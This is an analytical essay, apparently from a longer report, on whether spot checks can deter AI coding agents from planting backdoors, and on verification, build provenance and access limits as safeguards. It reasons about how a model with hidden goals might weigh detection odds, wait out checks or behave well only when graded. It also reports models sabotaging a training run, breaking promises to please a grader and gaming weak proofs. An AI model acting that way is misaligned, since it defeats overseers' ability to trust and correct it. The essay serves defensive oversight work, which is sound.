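The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence when it promises more than anything else they could do with their time. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, deterrence therefore requires that

*p* × *F* > *G*

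where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from the offence.

Suppose someone offers a programmer $100,000 to plant a backdoor, and the programmer would count dismissal and prosecution as a loss of $2 million. To deter the programmer, the chance of punishment has to exceed 5%. If reviewers find half of the planted flaws in the changes they read, and always recognise them as deliberate, the company has to read more than 10% of the programmer's changes.

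A planted flaw brings no penalty if reviewers mistake it for an honest error. The table shows how large the penalty must be to deter a model, as a multiple of the gain from one sabotaged change, under several ways of reviewing code.

| What people read | Chance of finding a given flaw | Penalty needed if readers recognise every flaw they find as deliberate | Penalty needed if they recognise one in five |
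|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of all changes, carefully | 1% | 100 times the gain | 500 times |
| 40% of changes to sensitive code, carefully | 20% | 5 times | 25 times |
| Every change, routinely | 12% | About 8 times | About 42 times |
| Every change, carefully | 50% | 2 times | 10 times |

Spot checks deter a model better if sabotage pays off only after many changes. If a plan needs 100 sabotaged changes, careful readers of a 2% sample have a 63% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise it as sabotage, a penalty of 1.6 times the gain from the whole plan is enough to deter the model.

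Under Becker's condition, halving the chance of punishment and doubling the penalty leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on police. Becker suggests that this may be why some countries punished crimes harshly but seldom caught anyone. A company has less room to raise the penalty for a model, because the worst it can do is retrain or withdraw the model, so it has to rely more on raising the chance of detection. That may also work better, at least with people. Becker cites judges' experience and American crime statistics suggesting that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity.

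The inspector chooses how often to check, though this section has so far treated the chance of a check as fixed. Game theorists call this an inspection game: one player decides whether to cheat, and the other decides whether to pay for a check. If the company never reads the programmer's code, the programmer takes the bribe. If it always reads the code, the programmer refuses the bribe, and the company finds nothing and is tempted to stop reading. Neither policy is stable, so the company does best to check at random.

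The unpredictability of spot checks matters as much as the amount of code read. A company that read every change made on Mondays and none made from Tuesday to Friday would read about a fifth of its code, twice the 10% that the example requires, but it would not deter sabotage on the other four days.

The company also gains by committing in advance to a rate of checking. If it announces that it will read slightly more than 10% of changes, and does so, the programmer has no reason to accept the bribe. But the readers will then find nothing year after year, and a manager looking for savings may conclude that the checks are useless.

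### What audits do to people

Field experiments show that the threat of an audit can change people's behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with public money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly selected 283 of the villages, by subdistrict, and officials there learned before construction started that an audit was certain.

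To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and wages, and Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. Olken's team also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money for the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Auditors visited some of the villages that expected an audit during construction, and others only after the engineers had finished measuring. The effect did not differ significantly between these two groups, so Olken credits the threat of an audit rather than anything the auditors did on site.

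Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain, because an audit often did not lead to punishment. Auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually missing paperwork or a skipped procedure, which does not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. The threat worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and Olken estimates that missing spending there fell to about 6%. This fits Becker's condition, since those village heads had more to lose.

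Officials in the audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Checks on code could likewise lead a model to sabotage work that nobody checks, such as experiments or training data.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and none of the others. The next year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit. Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that they reported themselves. Neither affected income that employers and banks reported directly to the tax office, where there was very little cheating to begin with. An automatic record of a coding agent's commands could serve a similar purpose to these employer and bank reports,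 as long as the agent can't alter it.

Neither experiment shows that a small sample deters much. Olken compared villages that were certain to be audited with villages that had a 4% chance. No village had a zero chance, so the results can't show whether the 4% chance deterred anyone. A model may also lack things that can help an audit deter people, such as a reputation, a livelihood and a memory of what happened to a neighbour.

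### Whether the conditions hold for a model

A check can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Geerken and Gove's *Deterrence* describes deterrence as communication meant to convince potential offenders that the authorities will probably detect and punish an offence. Early in Olken's experiment, auditors visited one village in each audited subdistrict to show that the threat was real. An employee might hear that a colleague was dismissed, but a coding agent often starts a task with no memory of earlier ones, so it learns about checks only from its instructions, its training data or the files it works with.

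The model also needs some idea of how likely it is to get caught. In April, Anthropic reported some evidence that Mythos Preview could not reliably judge when a covert action would succeed. A model that overestimates the risk of getting caught is easier to deter, but one that underestimates it may act anyway and get caught.

Retraining or withdrawing a model penalizes it only if doing so would interfere with its goals. An overeager agent that deletes the wrong files is trying to finish its task, and the possibility of being retrained next month may not affect what it does. The same may be true of context-dependent misalignment, since the harmful goal might not outlast the task that triggered it. But a model with one consistent hidden goal could take a small step now to make a larger one possible later, so it would have a reason to avoid being retrained or withdrawn.

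A model also has more to lose from discovery than a dishonest employee does. When a company catches one programmer planting a backdoor, the other programmers keep their jobs. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one backdoor that people recognise as deliberate makes all the copies suspect, and the company can withdraw them together. If the model's goals include what its other copies can achieve, a single sabotaged change puts all of that at risk.

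This penalty may be less severe than it seems. A company that depends on a model for most of its programming might hesitate to withdraw it over one ambiguous flaw. Becker notes that judges and juries may similarly be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh. AI companies also replace their models often. A model that expects to be replaced in three months would lose only three months of work if caught. It could lose more if it also cares about what its successors do, because the developer might change how it trains them.

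How much the model stands to gain is the hardest condition to assess. The rewards of most human crimes are small compared with years in prison, but a model that expected a backdoor to free later models from human control might value that far more than anything its developer could take away. Becker's condition assumes that offenders keep the gain when they are caught, so in this case it would fail even if detection were certain.

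For a backdoor, that assumption is too pessimistic. If engineers remove it before anyone uses it, the model gains nothing, and the condition becomes

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

At a 1% chance of detection this makes almost no difference, since the penalty still has to be 99 times the gain. At 90%, a penalty of one ninth of the gain is enough. A model with an enormous amount to gain is therefore hard to deter by checking a small sample of code, but thorough checking of the most sensitive code might still deter it.

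A patient model might also wait. In Becker's theory of crime, an offender compares the crime with the alternatives, and one alternative is to behave well until a better opportunity comes. Spot checks might then delay sabotage without preventing it. The delay is useful if people spend it improving their tests, but dangerous if they give the model more access in the meantime.

### How models behave when they think someone is watching

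Some evidence on these questions comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can find and suppress patterns in a model's internal activity that are associated with the idea of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

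This suggests that the model's good behaviour in tests depends a little on recognising them, though less so for the behaviours closest to sabotage. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that behaves well only in tests, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

A July 2026 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found larger effects. The study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), examined how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. A model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do what its developer intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the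 researchers had to make the two aims conflict.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and choose between keeping that promise and completing the task. The difference between the two copies' choices shows how strongly the model favors what its grader rewards.

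The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could complete its task only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. So did tests of harmless choices, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader more over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their preferences among those other three changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to authority.

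These results are encouraging for deterrence because they show that a belief about oversight can have a large effect on what a model does. The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any of the documents, and the belief that the grader rewards honesty cut this to 9%. But a model that keeps its word because it expects a reward may stop when it thinks nobody is grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model is least reliable where oversight is missing or flawed, as it is for most unread code.

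Their choice of method is also relevant to how a company might announce its checks. They taught the models the grader's preferences through training documents rather than in the prompt, because a model might not believe the prompt, or might take it for a test and do whatever it thought the testers wanted. An agent could react the same way to instructions that mention random human review. Training on documents also has a weakness, since the models did not always recall what they had learned when a task called for it.

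These studies did not measure the effect of spot checks on code. Anthropic changed whether a model recognised that it was being tested, but a model can be certain that its work is real and still expect someone to read it. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model thought its grader rewarded. They did not vary how likely a check was, or threaten the model with retraining or withdrawal. Most of their tasks were short, and the results come from one training run of a model much older than today's coding agents.

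To measure deterrence directly, researchers would have to vary how much of its code a model expects people to read, and count how often it sabotages a task. They could adapt the documents that Højmark and colleagues used. The model would have to commit sabotage fairly often without the prospect of a check, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it secretly interfered with a training run in 11 of 20 trials. If that prospect reduced the rate from 55% to 40%, researchers would need about 170 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply to a model acting on an objection to one task, and a model with a long-term plan might respond differently.

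### What a company can count on

The best argument for deterrence is that it should work on the kind of model that audits are most likely to miss. A careful model with a lasting hidden aim would probably know about the checks, and getting caught could end its chance to pursue that aim and put its other copies at risk. If its plan needed many sabotaged changes, checking even a small sample would probably expose it. Anthropic accepts that a model may have done nothing harmful because it couldn't risk getting caught, in which case deterrence would already have stopped it.

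The known incidents suggest that spot checks may not deter a model. The models that broke into real systems seem to have been reckless, and Mythos 5 kept going despite many signs that its targets were real. An agent that ignores evidence that it is harming strangers may also ignore the chance that someone will read its code. Deterrence also doesn't remove a hidden aim, so it can fail later if the company cuts the sample or produces more code without enlarging the sample.

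A company can't tell from its own records whether spot checks deter a model, because reviewers will find nothing if the model is honest, if it is deterred from sabotage, or if its sabotage goes undetected. A safety case that relied on deterrence would need evidence about the model's aims and how it views the risks of being caught, and a company with good evidence that the aims were harmless would hardly need deterrence. Until someone measures the deterrent effect, a safety case should give it no weight.

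Spot checks are worth having even if they deter nothing, because one discovery would greatly raise the estimated chance that a model is a saboteur. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 2% chance that the company's model is a saboteur, and that a saboteur would plant flaws in 100 of the year's million changes. If careful readers check 2% of the changes and recognise one in five of the flaws they find as deliberate, they have an 18% chance of exposing a saboteur. Suppose they also have a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest model. A year without a discovery would lower the manager's estimate only from 2% to just under 1.7%, but a single discovery would raise it to more than 25%, enough to justify suspending the model and rereading its most sensitive work.

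Spot checks are more useful if many companies use the same model. If only ten of a company's million changes are sabotaged, its readers have about a 2% chance of finding one and recognising it as deliberate. If 50 companies of that size face the same sabotage and check independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The others benefit only if that company tells them or the model's developer what it found.

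## Safeguards that do not depend on anyone reading the code

Human review, AI review and monitoring all depend on someone or something noticing a harmful change. Other safeguards can protect software even when nobody notices. They include mathematical proofs about code, checks on how a company built its programs, and limits on what each program can do. A company can also search its old code again whenever a better model comes out.

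### Proofs that code meets its specification

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. An engineer writes the specification, which states what the program must do, in a precise logical language. A person or an AI model then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows. The proof covers every possible input, unlike a test, which covers only the inputs it tries. *Vero* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build verified software, notes that a proof rules out every class of bug that the specification captures. The method suits code from a model that nobody fully trusts, because the checker rejects a false proof no matter who wrote it.

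The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls every other program's access to memory and devices. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, puts the whole project at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools, and thinks a repeat would take less than 10. It estimates that conventional certification to a high security level would have cost about $8.7 million, or $1,000 a line, and given less assurance.

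Few companies were willing to pay that much. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that formal methods are uncommon even among engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft.

### How far AI has cut the cost

In 2026, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify xv6, a small kernel that students use to learn about operating systems. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they planned the proof and worked on its intermediate specifications while the agents wrote most of the detail. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

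| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Human effort | About 20 person-years on the proof | Two authors over 102 days |

If both MIT authors worked on all 102 days, they spent about 0.03 days per line of code. By the same count, the seL4 proof took about 0.84 days per line, or 27 times as long. The seL4 team estimates that repeating its proof would take 10 person-years, which would reduce the ratio to at most about 14. These figures leave out the cost of running the agents, and the two proofs cover different properties. The MIT authors are also experts, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

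The xv6 proof is eight times as long as the seL4 proof but took far less human time. In *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*, microkerneldude (2025) had already cautioned against using the ratio of proof to code as a measure of effort. People don't have to read a long proof either, because the checker verifies it.

A second estimate comes from the German security company secunet, where agents wrote and verified about 76,000 lines of security software. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable work by hand. The estimate rests on a single comparison, which Philipp calls illustrative. A junior developer needed about six weeks for a module that took about six hours of supervision with agents. Three of the modules together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 of AI use.

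Verification tools are also becoming easier to use. Zhang and colleagues trained a model small enough for a company to run on its own machines, and it proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier system proved 27.06% of a different selection. By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reported that general coding agents did better than systems built specifically for proving theorems. Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's encryption library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

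### What a proof leaves out

Someone still has to decide what the program should do. Suppose a bank asks an agent for a program that moves money from one customer to another. The table gives three specifications, each stricter than the last, and for each one, a harmful program that would still meet it.

| Specification | Harmful program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The total of all balances stays the same | Pays the wrong customer |
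| In addition, the payer's balance falls by the right amount and the recipient's rises by the same amount | Makes the payment, then moves money between two other customers |
| In addition, no other balance changes | Makes the payment and sends the payer's details to a stranger |

A proof checker would correctly accept all three programs. A person who knows what the bank wants has to read the specification to find the gaps. The gap in the last row is the hardest to close by adding requirements, because the bank would have to list everything the program must not do.

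Philipp describes an accidental error of this kind. An agent writing software for secure remote logins put two values in the wrong order when it calculated an encryption key. The code passed every proof because nobody had specified the order. The mistake was found only when the program exchanged encrypted data with another organisation's software and the first message failed to decrypt. For most of the secunet modules, the agents proved only that the code was free of certain run-time errors, such as reading outside its own memory, and a backdoor need not cause any of these errors.

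The main xv6 theorem is much stronger, but it has gaps that matter for sabotage. Under this theorem, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only those words or one of a few listed error messages. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, so xv6 was also run to check that it responds. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's data.

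Reading a specification takes much less time than reading the code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) compares a 25-line specification with 5,000 lines of generated code. At 200 lines an hour, reading the code would take 25 hours, so even spending two hours on the specification would save more than 90% of the time. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) expects engineers to put the effort they once spent on code into defining what "correct" means.

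Agents can write specifications too. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that an almost fully automatic system produced more than 1,200 checked theorems about three existing programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This method finds mistakes with little human effort, but it is weak protection against sabotage because a hostile agent could write a specification that doesn't cover the sabotage. Philipp found that agents sometimes satisfied a weak check without fixing the code, and a person had to catch it.

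Every proof also depends on assumptions about things outside it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on the proof checker and on a formal description of the hardware, in which they found a bug. Philipp's proofs concern the source code, so a faulty compiler could still produce a faulty program. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) says that AI has reduced the work needed to produce proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them.

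For now, proof is most practical for small parts of a system that have a clear purpose and rarely change, such as a kernel, an encryption library or the code that decides who may see a file. Much of an ordinary product has no precise specification; nobody can write down in logic, for example, what makes a screen pleasant to use.

### Checking that the program matches its source

Users run compiled programs, so evidence about source code helps them only if the program was compiled from that source. Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoid the problem by proving their theorem about the compiled kernel itself, but most companies need a check that takes less work.

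One option is a reproducible build, which always turns the same source code into the same program, bit for bit. Two teams can build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If something was secretly added on one machine, the results will differ. To make a build reproducible, engineers have to remove anything that varies from run to run, such as the date that many tools write into their output. This can take a lot of work in an old project, but afterwards the check mainly requires a second build.

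A match shows only that both teams got the same result from the same input. In the XZ case, the packages that users downloaded differed from the public repository, so two teams that built from the package would have got matching copies of the backdoor. They would also have had to compare the package with the repository to find it.

Matching builds are no help either if both teams use the same corrupt compiler, which was the danger Thompson described. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2009 dissertation, offers an answer. It applies to a compiler that people normally build with an earlier copy of itself, and it has three steps:

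1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler.
2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from step 1 and the suspect compiler contain different bytes because different compilers produced them. But both came from the same source, so they should behave the same way and produce identical output in step 2. If the suspect compiler contains a backdoor that is absent from its source, the comparison in step 3 fails.

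Wheeler's conclusion holds only if the build is reproducible and the second compiler does not contain the same backdoor. The second assumption was fairly safe when separate groups of people wrote the two compilers, but it would be less safe if one AI model had written large parts of both. A match also shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so any backdoor in the source will be in the compiler too.

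Companies can also keep signed records of where each program came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public framework that began at Google, defines levels of trustworthiness for these records. At the first build level, the producer supplies a record of how it built the program. At the second, a hosted build service creates and digitally signs the record, so that anyone can detect later changes to it. At the third, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing key. The third level matters most for coding agents, because an agent that could use the key could sign a false record.

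The build levels cover how a program is built from its source code, so a company that wants to know who wrote the source has to record that separately. For each change, it could sign a record of the model and version that wrote the code, the request the model received, the person who made the request, and the person or system that approved the result. This takes little effort if the software that runs the agents does it automatically.

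Such records show where code came from, but a harmful change can have an accurate record. The contributor behind the XZ backdoor had permission to publish releases, so a signed record would have correctly named an authorised person. The records become much more useful once someone finds a backdoor. A company that learns a model has sabotaged its code can use them to list everything else the model wrote, which it would otherwise have to guess.

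### Limits on what a flawed program can do

The principle of least privilege is that each program, person or agent should have only the access it needs for its work. A program that prepares invoices has to read orders and write invoices, but it doesn't need to read passwords or contact arbitrary computers on the internet. If the operating system blocks both, a backdoor in the program can't do either. The same limits would stop the bank's payment program from sending customers' details to a stranger, even if its specification didn't forbid it. The invoice program could still do harm with the access it has, for instance by changing the amounts on invoices.

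Separation divides a system into components that can interact only in a few approved ways, so a small amount of well-checked code can limit what a large amount of unread code can do. For example, the xv6 theorem covers a command that runs an unverified program under restrictions. The proof shows that such a program can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except ones it was handed already open. The program can still print anything on the screen until the machine restarts.

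These limits take effort to set up because someone has to work out what each component needs. If the limits are too tight, the software stops working. The limits also fail if people configure them wrongly, which is how Claude models got onto the internet in the security tests that Anthropic disclosed. A company should test its limits regularly and make sure that coding agents can't change them.

Staged release reduces the number of people a flaw can hurt before anyone notices. If a company with a million users gives a new version to 1% of them first, a flaw that deletes files straight away affects 10,000 people. Staged release also delays updates, including urgent repairs. It protects much less against a backdoor, because whoever plans to use the backdoor can wait until everyone has the new version.

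Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is quick and easy if the company has kept the old version and the new one hasn't changed stored data in ways the old one can't handle. But it removes a backdoor only if the old version doesn't contain it. If an agent planted the backdoor in January and the company finds it in July, restoring December's version would also bring back every flaw that engineers have fixed since. They would usually have to find and remove the harmful code instead.

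Rollback restores the software but can't undo what the software has already done:

- Stolen information stays stolen, whether it is medical records, passwords or the weights of an AI model. A company can replace a password but not a medical history.
- Money that has reached an outsider's account may be impossible to recover.
- Physical damage and injuries remain after engineers correct the program that caused them.
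- Deleted data is lost for good if the program could also reach the backups.
- A model trained on poisoned data keeps what it learned, so the developer may have to train it again.
- A copy of an AI model running on someone else's computers is beyond the company's control.

When a harm would be permanent, a company has to prevent the action that causes it. It could require a second approval from outside the program for large payments, impose a waiting period before permanent deletion, or keep backups that no program can alter. Each of these makes the software slower or less convenient, so it makes sense to use them only for permanent harms.

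### Searching old code with newer models

A company that keeps its code can search it again with each new model, and experience with the Firefox web browser suggests that this is worth doing. In March 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then found and fixed 271 in a later version while testing Mythos Preview. The two searches may have differed in effort, but the newer model found many flaws that the older one had missed.

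Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, has shown that fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source projects it has scanned.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
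| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is lower than 629 because it includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a repair. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities. Using the figure of 629, about seven in eight reported flaws still had no patch.

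The backlog is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 11,813 new findings between 8 September and 2 November, but only 15 more marked fixed. Anthropic's broader count of patches rose faster, but still by only 208 in about two months, from 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*) to 629.

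Some of the 37,966 findings are not real vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. The confirmed findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Claude also tends to overstate how serious its findings are. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

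Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Companies repair their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A company with unread code is better placed than a volunteer, though it still needs staff to judge the findings. The repairs are also new code, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that a person must review and approve every patch its scanning tool suggests.

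Companies also have less time to fix flaws than they used to. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. This applies to backdoors as well, since a company might find an old backdoor by using a stronger model, but if the code is public, an attacker with a similar model could find it just as soon.

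None of these counts separates deliberate flaws from accidental ones, and a team with a long backlog has little time to ask why each flaw is there. The team could at least use signed records to look for patterns, such as several serious flaws that came from one model and gave access to the same system.

### Which code still needs a human reader

People should first read the code where a flaw would do the most harm, where the other safeguards would not contain it, and where there is little to read. This gives roughly the following order of priority:

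1. Specifications, permissions, and the rules that decide which changes need a person's approval. These are short, and proofs and limits are only as good as the documents that define them.
2. The code that enforces those limits, including logins, access checks and the walls between components. A backdoor here could give an attacker access to everything the limits protect. Where someone has verified this code, people can read the specification instead.
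3. The tools that build, sign, release and roll back software. One flaw in them could reach every program the company makes, and could also block the repair.
4. Code that can cause permanent harm, such as code that moves money, deletes data, handles secret keys or controls machinery. At an AI company, this includes the code that prepares training data.
5. Ordinary features that run under tight limits. A random sample is enough here, because a flaw can do only limited damage and the company can usually undo it.

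The third and fourth places could change with the business. A hospital might put the code that controls its drug pumps above its release tools. The ranking depends on the access a program has, so a short, single-use script belongs near the top if it runs with full access to the company's systems.

Many companies could afford this. Suppose a product has a million lines of code, of which 40,000 fall into the first four groups. At 200 lines an hour, reading those lines carefully once takes 200 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole product. Since a careful reader may miss half the flaws, the company could have two people with different training read the lines separately, for a total of 400 hours. It would then have to read every later change to those lines, which is easier if agents can't edit them without a person's permission.
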